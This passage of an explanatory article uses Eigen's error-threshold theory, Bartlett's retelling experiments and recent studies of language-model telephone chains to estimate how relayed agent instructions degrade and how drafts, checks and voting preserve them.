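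The condition does not depend on how much harm each mutation does, provided that every mutation reduces reproduction by the same proportion. Milder mutations become more common because selection removes them more slowly. At equilibrium, mild and very harmful mutations therefore reduce average reproduction by the same factor, e^(−U).

In this theory, large viral populations accumulate the same mutations at a given mutation rate whether they are shrinking or stable. A high number of mutations in a sample of viral genomes therefore doesn't prove that a drug is eradicating the virus. Researchers also have to know how many new infected cells each infected cell leads to, which is harder to measure.

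Schuster accepted that a virus can die out without reaching the error threshold, but argued that crossing the threshold would probably also kill it, because the host's defences would eliminate a population whose sequences drift at random. He cites a model by Tejero and colleagues (2010) in which a rising mutation rate takes a population past the threshold and later to extinction if the share of lethal mutations is low. If that share is high, the population dies out without crossing the threshold.

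The second outcome seems more likely for poliovirus because so many mutations ruin its genome. If so, evidence that drugs can kill a virus by raising its error rate supports the extinction condition and has little bearing on Eigen's condition.

### Mutagenised viruses that adapted

Even predictions based on the extinction condition have sometimes been poor. In *Evolution at a high imposed mutation rate* (2010), Springman, Keller and colleagues grew T7, a virus of bacteria, with a substance that caused about four non-lethal mutations per genome per generation, hundreds of times the usual rate. They expected the virus to multiply much more slowly, but after 200 generations it was multiplying faster than before.

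The mutations had still done damage. The average genome had accumulated more than 200, and each infected bacterium released about 80 per cent fewer viruses. But 28 mutations had become common in the population, presumably because they were beneficial, and together they more than made up for the harm. Simple versions of the theory leave out beneficial mutations. Matuszewski and colleagues suggest that this omission, interactions between mutations, and differences in how harmful mutations are, are among the reasons why tests of the theory have largely failed to match its predictions.

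Some researchers find the best evidence for extinction through mutation in experiments with small populations, such as yeast cultures deliberately kept small. In small populations, chance helps eliminate the best versions, as in Muller's ratchet. A large virus population is harder to drive to extinction because it contains more variants that could lead to an improvement.

Molnupiravir, a drug for COVID-19, put the idea into wide clinical use from late 2021. The coronavirus builds the drug into its RNA, where it can pair with either of two letters and causes errors in later copies. The virus's proofreading removes little of it. In the MOVe-OUT trial (2022), which enrolled unvaccinated adults at high risk, 6.8 per cent of those given the drug went to hospital or died, compared with 9.7 per cent of those given a placebo. The PANORAMIC trial (2023) tested it in more than 25,000 British adults,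 most of them vaccinated. About 1 per cent went to hospital or died in both groups, although the treated patients reported recovering sooner.

In *A molnupiravir-associated mutational signature in global SARS-CoV-2 genomes* (2023), Sanderson, Hisner and colleagues searched public collections of virus genomes for the kinds of mutations that molnupiravir causes. They found viruses with many such mutations, mostly from 2022 onwards and from countries that used the drug widely. In some cases, several patients had closely related viruses with this pattern, so a mutated virus had probably passed from one person to another. Treatment evidently doesn't always drive the virus to extinction, and some genomes remain infectious after collecting many mutations at once. This doesn't refute the theory, since the drug may have caused too few harmful mutations in those patients, or they may have stopped taking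 it too early.

### What biology confirms and what remains untested

The evidence for Eigen's central idea is strongest where a function depends on accurate copying and selection acts on that function, as in the two hammerhead populations. Spiegelman's experiment supports the more general point that selection for fast copying preserves only the parts of a molecule needed for copying, whatever the shape of the fitness landscape.

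There is much weaker evidence that the threshold causes the inverse relation between length and error rate. Comparisons between species can't establish this, because species differ in many other ways, and the virus experiments varied the error rate but not the length. A direct test would use one enzyme to copy messages of different lengths, give each complete message the same advantage, and find the length at which the function disappears.

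## Retelling by people and by language models, 1932 to 2026

Beyond Eigen's threshold, a sequence drifts until it is effectively random, because every wrong letter is as likely as any other. People who misremember a story tend instead to replace a strange detail with a familiar one, so their version still makes sense. If language models do the same, a specification that passes through many of them may turn into a different but sensible-looking specification instead of noise.

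### Bartlett's chains

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied how a story or design changes as it passes through a group. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a reissued chapter of his 1932 book *Remembering*, he wrote that the story or design eventually reaches a "conventionalised" form, which differs from group to group. He used a method called serial reproduction, in which one person reads a text and writes it down from memory, the next person reads only that version and does the same, and so on, as in a relay of AI agents.

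Bartlett's best-known text was *The War of the Ghosts*, a Native American story. Hartland notes in *Bartlett (1932) Remembering*, a summary for students, that its vocabulary and grammar were strange to British readers. The story became shorter and more ordinary along a chain of retellings. Canoes turned into boats and the ghosts dropped out, leaving a plain story of a fight and a death. Bartlett also had people reproduce drawings from memory. In one chain, a stylised Egyptian owl became a recognisable cat, and nobody who saw only the last drawing would have guessed that the first showed an owl.

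Bartlett concluded that remembering is hardly ever exact. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that he overstated this. He had chosen folk tales partly because he expected them to change a lot, and he admitted that experimental conditions favour abbreviation. His own theory also implies that people should preserve material that fits what they already know. A later experiment supports this, as people preserved a familiar urban legend better than *The War of the Ghosts* over five reproductions. They also recalled more for a strict audience than for a lenient one.

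*Bartlett Revisited* reports a cleaner test with word lists. The experimenters counted the recalled words that were closely associated with a list but not on it, as "sleep" would be for a list with "bed" and "tired". When one person recalled a list repeatedly, the number of correct words stayed constant. When the list passed from person to person, that number fell markedly while the number of associated words held steady, so the associated words made up a growing share of what people recalled.

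Some features of a story survive retelling very well. In *Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings*, Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke collected 19,086 retellings from 12,840 people and found that the retellers preserved how positive or negative a story was.

### Copying or reconstruction

Some researchers treat culture much as Eigen treated molecules, and argue that copying accuracy limits how much of it can accumulate. Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland tested this in 2012 by simulating groups that invent, modify, combine and lose cultural traits. In their simulation, small improvements in copying accuracy greatly increased the amount of culture, and invention and refinement could not make up for poor copying. Claes Andersson applied the error threshold to Stone Age tools in 2011. He suggested that technology stood still for long periods because people could not retain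 more of it, even if they could invent it.

In a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, the limit depends on the number of people. Everyone in a group of N tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary by an amount β, so a lucky or inventive learner occasionally surpasses the teacher. The average skill then changes in each generation by

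−α + β(ln N + 0.577).

The skill survives in a group of about 230 people if α is six times β, but it takes about 620 if α is seven times β. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania lost bone tools and other technology after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland. Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed the explanation in 2016, arguing that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't support a general link between population size and complexity.

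As in Eigen's formula, selection counteracts the errors and appears inside a logarithm. Selection occurs here because learners pick the best version they can find. In a relay, each agent sees only one message, so N is 1 and there is nothing to pick from. The skill then declines unless α is less than 0.577β.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber has argued since the 1980s that people reconstruct what they hear from fragments and from what they already know, rather than copying it. In his view, different people tend to depart from the original in the same directions, so retold versions move towards an attractor, a form they approach whatever version they started from.

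A simple calculation shows how this differs from random drift. Suppose each retelling keeps 90 per cent of a text's distance from the attractor, in length or tone for example, and adds a random change of typical size 1. After 20 retellings, only 12 per cent of the original distance is left. The spread caused by the random changes levels off at about 2.3, whereas without the attractor it would reach 10 after 100 retellings and keep growing.

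A tradition can therefore be stable even if every retelling is inaccurate, as Nicolas Claidière and Sperber argued in 2007. Henrich and Robert Boyd had already replied to Sperber that selection still matters where several strong attractors exist, because people choose between them. The two positions are probably compatible to that extent. Neither is much help to the project lead with the billing brief, who needs this particular text to arrive and gains nothing if a different one is stable.

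### A chain of Bayesian learners

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked out in 2007 where one kind of reconstruction leads. In their model, called iterated learning, each learner sees examples from the previous learner, infers the rule behind them and produces examples for the next. Let h be a possible rule and d the examples. All learners share the same prior, p(h), which is the probability they give each rule before seeing anything. After seeing d, they update it by Bayes' rule to the posterior

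p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d).

Each learner then draws a rule at random from the posterior, so a rule with a posterior probability of 30 per cent gets chosen 30 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that some learner in the chain holds each rule h with exactly its prior probability. The examples d then appear with probability Σ_h p(d | h) p(h), which is p(d). The next learner holds rule h′ with probability

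Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′).

So once a chain reaches the prior, it stays there. If every rule can eventually lead to every other, the chain reaches the prior from any starting point. In the long run, its output reflects what the learners expected beforehand and contains no information about the first learner's rule.

In the billing brief, suppose agents expect a database to use the usual port, 5432, in 80 per cent of cases and 5433 in the rest, and each handoff garbles one into the other with probability 10 per cent. When an agent reads 5433, its posterior for 5433 is only 69 per cent, because the number may be a garbled 5432. The table gives the chance that an agent further down the chain settles on 5433.

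| Hops | If the brief had 5433 | If the brief had 5432 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |

After ten hops the original port makes practically no difference. If the garbling rate is 1 per cent instead of 10, this takes about 100 hops. The unaided chain of bits described earlier ended in a coin toss, but here the usual port ends up with an 80 per cent chance and the unusual one with 20. The agents' expectations therefore protect ordinary items at the expense of unusual ones. A test that used only ordinary facts would overestimate how well a relay works, and a project lead presumably writes a long brief because much of it can't be guessed.

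The result depends on learners drawing from the posterior. If they always chose the more probable port, they would believe whatever they read in this example, and the chain would end at fifty-fifty. With a prior of 95 per cent for 5432, the same learners would take every 5433 for a mistake, and 5433 would disappear after one hop.

Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the idea on people in 2007. Each participant learned from examples how one quantity depends on another, and their answers became the next person's examples. Most chains ended with a rising straight line, including chains whose first learner had seen random pairs.

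*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) interprets the behaviour of the language model LLaMA-2 in the same way. Over ten generations, five runs became more alike in word order, grammar and variety of constructions, and the paper interprets their common end state as the model's implicit prior over language. But the runs differed little at the start, so this is weaker evidence than convergence from very different starting points would be.

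### Language models play the telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started with 20 texts written by people and chosen to vary widely. They used six language models and ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of text, model and instruction. The three instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, and to continue it. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were at each step.

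They avoided talk of priors, because they doubted that language models have them in the sense that people do. Instead they fitted a straight line to each property:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is 0, the end of the chain doesn't depend on the beginning. If s is 1 and I is 0, the chain preserves the property on average. For values of s between 0 and 1, applying the formula repeatedly leads to the value I/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. The bias at each step can be so small that it is hard to notice in a single rewrite. For example, if s is 0.3 after 50 steps and the change is equally strong at each step, every step preserves 97.6 per cent of the distance from the attractor.

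The formula gave an attractor in every combination of model, instruction and property. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and most texts quickly lost almost all of their toxicity. Positivity largely survived rephrasing but changed more under the looser instructions. GPT-3.5 shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. Overall, attraction was weakest when models had to rephrase a text and strongest when they continued one, so the freedom an instruction leaves matters a great deal.

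A slope near zero means the end value no longer depends on the starting value, but the end values could still be scattered. For toxicity, they cluster in one place. For positivity, the two Llama models ended up with two clusters, which a single attractor doesn't describe well. None of the four properties measures whether a deadline or a port number survived.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase single sentences 50 times and examined the exact wording. When a model always chose the most probable next word, it usually settled on one sentence or cycled through a few. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Under this rule the same input always produces the same output, so once a sentence recurs, the cycle must repeat. The alternation is harmless here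 because both sentences mean the same thing.

When the models chose among probable words at random, as they do in ordinary use, they took much longer to repeat themselves, and some were still producing new sentences at the end. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred within 50 steps, although individual sentences in them did. Alternating between two models produced more variety but did not stop sentences from recurring. So even when a text's tone or length settles to an attractor, its wording may keep changing.

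### Facts in repeated translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues studied how well facts survive repeated translation. They had small language models translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. They then split each result into statements and had another model check each one against the original. This check catches false statements but not omissions.

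News articles lost accuracy about five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French, probably because the models' training data contained less Thai. In chains of translation through Thai, French, Chinese and German in random order, only about 5 per cent of the statements still agreed with the original after ten rounds, and 4 per cent after 100.

One article began with a lorry driver who was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus had received the fine. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a large rock, followed by an explosion. Every version is a grammatical news item about a road accident. The number 50,000 survived throughout, but it had changed from the car's value to the amount of compensation, so a check for the number alone would have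 missed the error.

A stricter instruction, which forbade adding, omitting or changing details, preserved more of the original. So did lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable word. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in translation through French dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. The model had reached a helpful attractor, a wording close to the original that it could keep reproducing. When models rephrased text within English at their default settings, accuracy was still declining after 100 rounds.

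These models had seven to nine billion parameters and were far weaker than the models companies now use as agents. The rates of loss are therefore out of date, but the lorry article is still a good example of a bad copy.

### Programs that change without selection

The closest counterpart to Eigen's model without selection is an experiment in which a language model repeatedly changes a program and nobody tests whether the result is any good. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) used short programs for moving around a grid. Each chain consisted of 300 mutations, and each valid new program replaced the old one. The experimenters compared 150 of these chains, which used 50 wordings of the prompt, with chains in which a conventional algorithm replaced a random part of the program each time.

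The random mutations behaved much as one would expect from Eigen's sequences. On average, a chain of random mutations passed through about 270 different programs with 143 structures. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details such as "left" and "right". The language model's chains had fewer than 20 structures in 87 per cent of cases. The model mostly changed details within a few templates and often alternated between two programs.

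The counts don't establish that the chains drifted towards standard programs. When the model was told to apply "a small mutation", a chain had 1.7 structures on average, and most chains kept to variants of a single one. That was presumably the structure they had started with, in which case the model was preserving the original form. Demonstrating a common attractor would require showing that different starting programs end up with the same structure. Gurkan and colleagues mention better evidence of this kind from pictures. Arend Hintze and colleagues had programs repeatedly describe an image and draw a new one from the description, and their 700 runs ended in just 12 visual motifs.

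The wording of the instruction and the choice of model both made a large difference. When Gurkan and colleagues asked for "exploratory modifications", the same model produced about 140 structures per chain, nearly as many as random mutation. GPT-5 Mini, when set to reason through a problem before answering, produced up to 225. Language models often converge, but the output of some can vary as widely as that of a random process when the instruction allows it.

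### Why a plausible text hides its losses

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested both what survives a chain of retellings and how readers respond to the result. They ran 100-hop chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each agent to share "the important parts" of a message with the next. That instruction encourages omission, unlike an instruction to preserve every fact.

Their first text was a news article about a library renovation with 26 marked facts. On average, 8.8 of them survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 hops. If every fact were equally likely to be lost at every hop, a chain with a third of its facts left after 20 hops would have almost none left after 100. Evidently, some facts are much more likely to survive than others, or a short message is easier to pass on whole. The name of the city always survived, while half of the quotations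 and hedges were gone within one to three hops.

They also wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners with the same content but different degrees of confidence, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 hops, all scored close to 4.4, with only a faint trace of their original order. If this carries over to instructions, a strict prohibition and a mild preference could end up sounding equally firm. A post full of disgust also became close to neutral, in contrast to the human retellings collected by Breithaupt and colleagues.

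Readers found the relayed sweetener texts more credible and trustworthy than the originals, whether the original had been tentative or certain. Those who read the relayed library article could answer 42 per cent of factual questions, compared with 81 per cent for those who read the original. They did rate the relayed article as less informative, perhaps because it had shrunk from 195 words to about 50, but noticing that something is missing doesn't tell readers what it is.

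Replacement is harder to notice than omission. If a block is too badly damaged, Shannon's receiver picks a valid but wrong block, which looks as good as the right one. An agent can fail in the same way when it repairs a garbled brief by filling in what briefs usually contain. A port number with a letter in it would stop the billing migration at once, and somebody would look up the correct one. An agent would have to compare a wrong port that looks normal with the original brief to find the error.

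## The formula applied to relayed instructions

Attractors help explain what a damaged brief turns into. How soon the damage begins depends on the error rate, the length of the brief and the number of hops. Eigen's formula can describe this once each of its quantities has a counterpart in the relay. The counterparts and figures below are simple arithmetic, not published results, except where a source is named.

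| Eigen's model | Relayed specification |
|---|---|
| Symbol | Item |
| One round of copying | One hop |
| Error rate u | Chance that a hop drops or changes a given item |
| Length L | Number of items that all have to be right |
| Master sequence | The brief with every item right |
| Superiority σ | Whatever gives intact versions more successors than faulty ones |
| Back mutation | A later agent's lucky guess at the right item |

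An item counts as right if its meaning is unchanged, so harmless rewording isn't an error. Superiority (σ) is the hardest quantity to translate, because agents pass on faulty briefs as readily as faithful ones. It is 1 unless something outside the brief favours intact versions, such as a program or a person comparing drafts with their source.

### A limit on length times depth

If σ is 1, ln σ is zero, and so is the maximum length that can last for ever. But a real relay ends after some number of hops, and the brief only has to last that long. All L items survive k hops with probability q^(Lk), which falls to one half when

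Lk = ln 2 / (−ln q) ≈ ln 2 / u.

The limit therefore applies to the instruction's length multiplied by the number of hops. At an error rate of 0.001, this product can reach about 693, so 100 items can travel about 7 hops and 10 items about 69. The table gives the number of hops after which half of all relays have made at least one error.

| Items | u = 0.01 | u = 0.001 | u = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
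| 10 | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| 100 | less than 1 | 7 | 69 |
| 1,000 | less than 1 | less than 1 | 7 |

The product, 693, is also Eigen's maximum length for this error rate and a superiority of 2. A master that copies itself twice as fast as its competitors can persist with half of its copies faulty, and a 50 per cent success requirement likewise allows half of the relays to fail. But selection makes up for the losses in every generation, whereas in a relay the same allowance has to cover all the hops together.

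The project lead with the billing brief would probably want better than even odds. At the same error rate, a 99 per cent chance that everything arrives limits the product of items and hops to about 10, so ten items could travel one hop.

### Every item or most of them

After seven hops at an error rate of 0.001, each item has a 99.3 per cent chance of being right, and a 100-item brief contains an average of 0.7 wrong items. Someone who spot-checks ten items in a brief has a 7 per cent chance of finding an error, although about half of the briefs contain at least one.

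A brief can survive many more hops if the task tolerates some errors. If the migration succeeds with any 95 of the 100 items, the brief has an even chance of lasting about 58 hops instead of 7. A brief of 1,000 items that needs any 950 of them lasts about 52 hops, so being ten times as long hardly matters. The same effect makes Shannon's long blocks reliable.

L should therefore count only the items that must all be right. If those are the 15 prohibitions in the billing brief, they can survive about 46 hops at this error rate, even if the phone numbers are copied wrongly.

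The formula also treats omissions and substitutions alike, but omissions are much easier to catch. If the project lead numbers the items, ordinary software can compare the numbers before and after each hop and make the agent try again when one is missing. If four in five errors are omissions and the software catches all of them, the error rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0002, and the 100-item brief lasts about 35 hops instead of 7. The software wouldn't catch a substitution, such as a wrong port number, because the item is still on the list.

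### Several drafts and a perfect check

Now suppose that each agent writes n drafts of the brief, and a perfect check passes on an intact one if there is one. A single draft is intact with probability q^L, so the hop succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q^L)^n.

The table shows the result for ten drafts and an error rate of 1 per cent.

| Items | One draft is intact | The hop succeeds | Hops until half of relays fail |
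|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 99.99% | 7,500 |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 66 |
| 230 | 10% | 65% | less than 2 |
| 460 | 1% | 9% | less than 1 |

A hop produces nq^L intact drafts on average, and one is enough. That average falls to 1 at a length of about ln n / u, which is Eigen's formula with the number of drafts in place of the superiority. This length is about 230 items for ten drafts and 460 for a hundred.

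This is a steep decline but not a true threshold. In Eigen's infinite population, a master that makes slightly more than one flawless copy per round persists for ever. A relay passes on only one brief, and one unlucky hop can spoil it. The check compares drafts with the brief the agent received, so once a fault gets through, later checks will preserve it. No length is safe for ever, but even above 230 items an intact draft occasionally turns up. With ten drafts, the brief must grow by almost 600 items for the success rate of a hop to fall from 99 to 1 per cent.

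With a perfect check, an agent could also keep drafting until a draft passes. Length is then limited by how many drafts the agent can make, and the number needed grows exponentially with length. At an error rate of 1 per cent per item, getting an intact copy takes about 3 drafts for 100 items, 10 for 230, 100 for 460 and 23,000 for 1,000.

A true threshold can return if each generation passes on many versions instead of one. Computer scientists have proved this for evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve a string of bits by copying it with random errors and keeping the best copies. *The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA* (Antipov, Doerr and Yang, 2019) studies one that discards the parents in every generation. It must reach a string of L ones, and copying flips each bit with probability 1/L, so about 37 per cent of copies are flawless. Earlier work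 had shown that the program succeeds in reasonable time if it makes somewhat more than 2.7 copies per parent and the population isn't too small. If it makes somewhat fewer, it takes exponentially long. At 2.7 copies per parent, each parent leaves one flawless copy on average, which is Eigen's condition.

Antipov and colleagues found that, close to that ratio, the outcome depends on the number of parents. In small populations, the number of best strings rises and falls at random until none is left. Larger populations produce even better strings before that happens, and slightly faulty copies of those better strings replenish the level below.

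A relay that keeps one draft resembles an algorithm with a single parent. For a string of L bits, that algorithm needs about 2.18 ln L copies per generation, which is 10 for 100 bits and 20 for 10,000. The number grows even though each copy still averages one error, because longer strings take more generations to improve and one unlucky generation can undo the progress.

### Checking each item separately

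Ten drafts of a 460-item brief rarely include an intact one, but almost every item is right in at least one of them. If the check can judge items separately, the agent can assemble the brief from the right items of different drafts, much as recombination rebuilds a complete molecule from damaged ones. An item now fails only if all n drafts get it wrong, so the hop succeeds with probability

(1 − u^n)^L.

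For 460 items and an error rate of 1 per cent, two drafts checked item by item give a 96 per cent chance of success, compared with 9 per cent for ten drafts checked only as whole briefs. The next table shows how many hops a 100-item brief lasts before its chance of success falls below the same 50 per cent cutoff.

| Drafts per hop | Check of the whole brief | Check of each item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1 | less than 1 |
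| 2 | 1 | 69 |
| 3 | 2 | 6,900 |
| 5 | 6 | 69 million |
| 10 | 66 | practically unlimited |

Each additional draft allows 100 times as many items at the same risk. To keep a hop's chance of failure below δ, an agent needs about ln(L/δ) / ln(1/u) drafts, so the number of drafts grows only with the logarithm of the length L. Total length hardly matters because each item is selected separately, as on a multiplicative landscape.

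Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found the same two kinds of growth for voting. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent made one move and reported the new position to the next. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. The run contained no errors, although it used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini.

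If an answer is right with probability p and has a single rival, it wins by a margin of r votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^r).

At an error rate of one in a thousand, a margin of two votes gives a 35 per cent chance of getting through the whole puzzle, and a margin of three gives 99.9 per cent. The required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of moves. But if each agent makes m moves at a time and the vote is on the whole batch, the computation required grows as 1/p^m, where p is the chance of getting a single move right, because two answers rarely agree on every move. At 1 per cent error, voting on batches of 1,000 moves would take about 23,000 times as much computation as voting on single moves.

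Every agent in this experiment received the puzzle's strategy word for word in its prompt, and only the last move and the position of the disks went through the relay. The result is good evidence that frequent small checks work, but it doesn't show that a long strategy would survive a million restatements.

### When the check makes mistakes

Real checks pass some faulty drafts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this limits the accuracy of repeated attempts, whatever the computing budget. In its programming experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that the harm from wrong answers that passed the check outweighed the benefit of more attempts.

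Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let Q be the chance that a draft is intact, τ the share of intact drafts that pass the check and f the share of faulty drafts that pass. If the agent picks at random among the drafts that pass, then as the number of drafts grows, its chance of picking an intact one approaches

τQ / (τQ + f(1 − Q)).

The table applies this to the earlier example, with a check that passes every intact draft and 5 per cent of faulty ones.

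| Items | Perfect check, 10 drafts | Faulty check, 10 drafts | Faulty check, unlimited drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 92% |
| 230 | 65% | 54% | 69% |
| 460 | 9% | 8% | 17% |

Intact drafts pass this check 20 times as often as faulty ones, and making more drafts does not increase that ratio, τ/f. Even with unlimited drafts, the chance of picking an intact one therefore falls to one half at a length of about ln(τ/f) / u, or 300 items here. This is Eigen's formula with τ/f as the superiority.

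*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) argues that when an answer to a mathematical problem passes only after many attempts, the pass is more likely to be false, because the failures suggest that correct answers are rare. Likewise, an agent whose first nine drafts fail has good reason to distrust a tenth that passes.

Errors in the check also limit what checking items separately can achieve. If the check misses 5 per cent of wrong items, extra drafts can reduce the error rate per item from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent at best. A 100-item brief then lasts at most about 14 hops, 20 times as many as without a check, and the number of hops is again inversely proportional to the brief's length.

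Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured how a language model performs as the check. They gave models writing tasks with up to ten instructions and compared the verdicts of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with those of exact rules. With five instructions, GPT-4o judged that 82 per cent of responses followed all of them, but only 57 per cent did. With a longer list, its figure was 66 per cent and the true figure was 21 per cent. Both gaps fit a judge that passes every correct response and about 56 per cent of faulty ones. If so, GPT-4o was equally lenient with both lists, and its verdicts were less reliable for the longer one because more of the responses were faulty.

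Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote leaves a lower share of correct answers among those that pass than a single judge would if it increases false passes by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose half the drafts are intact, and one judge passes 80 per cent of these and 30 per cent of the faulty ones. If a majority vote passes 85 and 35 per cent, the share of intact drafts among those that pass drops from 73 to 71 per cent.

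### Error rates that change with length

The calculations so far assume that an item's error rate doesn't depend on the number of other items. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested a similar assumption on 15 models. She asked for short texts that met up to 12 conditions at once, such as avoiding a certain letter or having exactly three paragraphs, and checked each condition with fixed rules. On average, models met a single condition 72 per cent of the time, and each additional condition reduced the success rate per condition by about 8 per cent of its value.

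These tests measured how well instructions were obeyed rather than how accurately they were passed on. The same short text also had to meet all the conditions, so meeting one could make another harder to meet, whereas restating one deadline does little to hinder restating another. The error rates therefore can't be used to estimate those of a relay, but they are a reason to doubt that u stays constant.

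If the error rate u grows in proportion to length, the limit applies to the square of the length. Suppose u is 0.001 for a brief of 100 items and 0.002 for one of 200. The longer brief then lasts fewer than 2 hops, compared with 3.5 at a constant rate. Splitting a brief would then help, though it would make no difference at a constant error rate. Two relays with 50 items each would have an even chance of both staying intact for about 14 hops, twice as long as a single relay with all 100.

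The best models may be less sensitive to length if the specification has sections. *LIFT* (2026) reports that when the number of conditions per section stayed the same, conditions elsewhere in the document had only a mild effect on leading models, while smaller models continued to get worse.

### Items that depend on each other

A brief may state some facts twice, or state one that follows from another. Suppose 40 of the 100 items form 20 pairs in which each item implies the other. If one item of a pair goes missing, the next agent can restore it from the other, so almost only the 60 unpaired items count towards L, and the brief lasts about 12 hops instead of 7. Substitutions are harder to repair, because an agent that reads two different port numbers can detect that one is wrong but not which.

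An error in one item can also spread to the items that depend on it. If one agent mistakenly changes the starting date and the next recalculates 25 deadlines from it, that single mistake makes 26 items wrong.

Some ways of scoring a chain of steps can't show whether later agents recover from an error. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave small and medium-sized models chains of up to eight tool calls in which each call used the result of the one before. None of the 869 calls that followed a wrong call matched the expected answers, and none could have, because those answers depended on numbers the models never saw. With this kind of scoring, the chance that a whole chain is right always equals the product of the success rates of its steps, so finding that they are equal is no evidence that agents can't recover. When the researchers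 instead judged each call by the value the model actually had, the success rate after an error was only 15 per cent lower for one model and 32 per cent lower for another.

For the billing brief, this means that an agent may work perfectly well from a wrong deadline.

### Errors that come together

Vasileva found that failures to meet different conditions were nearly independent. Yet with eight conditions, models met each one 41 per cent of the time and all eight 5.7 per cent of the time. Eight independent chances of 41 per cent would all succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Most of the difference probably comes from averaging over very different models. Overall, the best model, GPT-5.5, met all the conditions in 64 per cent of its texts, and the worst did so in 7 per cent. One therefore can't apply the formula to an error rate averaged across several models.

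For the same average loss, a brief is more likely to stay intact if errors occur together. If agents drop items in blocks of ten, and each block has a 0.001 chance of being dropped per hop, a 100-item brief lasts 69 hops, compared with 7 if each item is dropped independently at the same rate, but it loses ten items at once when it fails.

For repeated drafts, however, shared errors are harmful. Iyengar gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which solved the average problem in a mathematics test 27 per cent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer for 96 per cent of them. The actual figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, if a prohibition looks so odd that agents leave it out of 90 per cent of drafts, all ten drafts lack it 35 per cent of the time. In those cases, even a perfect check of each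 item cannot recover the prohibition, because no draft contains it.

Retries also helped little in Vasileva's experiment, where taking the best of five attempts allowed only one or two more conditions. On her fitted curve, five independent attempts would have allowed nearly four more, though averaging over models exaggerates that figure.

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, two runs on the same 10,000 moves had no errors in common. At one error per thousand moves, each run would contain about ten errors, so the same moves don't always fail, but some could still fail more often than others. In the full puzzle, one move needed 18 rounds, which would almost never happen if all moves were equally easy. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this overlap in errors by discarding answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format.

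### A bound for chains of agents

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, derives a related formula for agents under attack, for example from malicious text that tries to take control of them. If each agent gives a wrong result with probability V, a chain of d agents does so with probability

1 − (1 − V)^d.

This has the same form as the model of lost intent in the first section, but V can include the effect of length. For a 100-item brief with an error rate of 0.001 per item, V is 9.5 per cent, and a chain of seven agents fails 50 per cent of the time, which matches the result of the calculation without selection.

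The formula assumes that agents fail independently, that they all have the same V, and that no agent corrects another's error. If agents can sometimes correct earlier errors, the formula gives an upper bound on the probability instead of its exact value. Maloyan warns that the bound is coarse and "not a universal law for arbitrary agent chains".

Models from the same family often share weaknesses, so their errors are probably not independent. If one attack defeats either all seven agents or none, the chain fails 9.5 per cent of the time, as often as a single agent. Maloyan points out that two agents with positively correlated errors always do better than the formula predicts, but for three or more, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to tell whether the chain will do better.

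The risk can also be higher than the formula gives if later agents are less reliable than the first. Noorain and colleagues observed such a decline in Llama 3.1 8B, whose success rate per call was 70 per cent for single calls and 54 per cent in chains of eight, even when all earlier calls were correct. For a chain like that, measuring V on the first agent alone would make the bound too low.

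## How much survives when models pass on a full text, 2025 to 2026

The formula needs an error rate, and experiments from 2026 give very different ones. In one, a chain of six agents lost nothing, while in another the fifth agent did no better than guessing. Most of the difference comes from what the agents had to do with the text before passing it on.

### A relay of twelve facts

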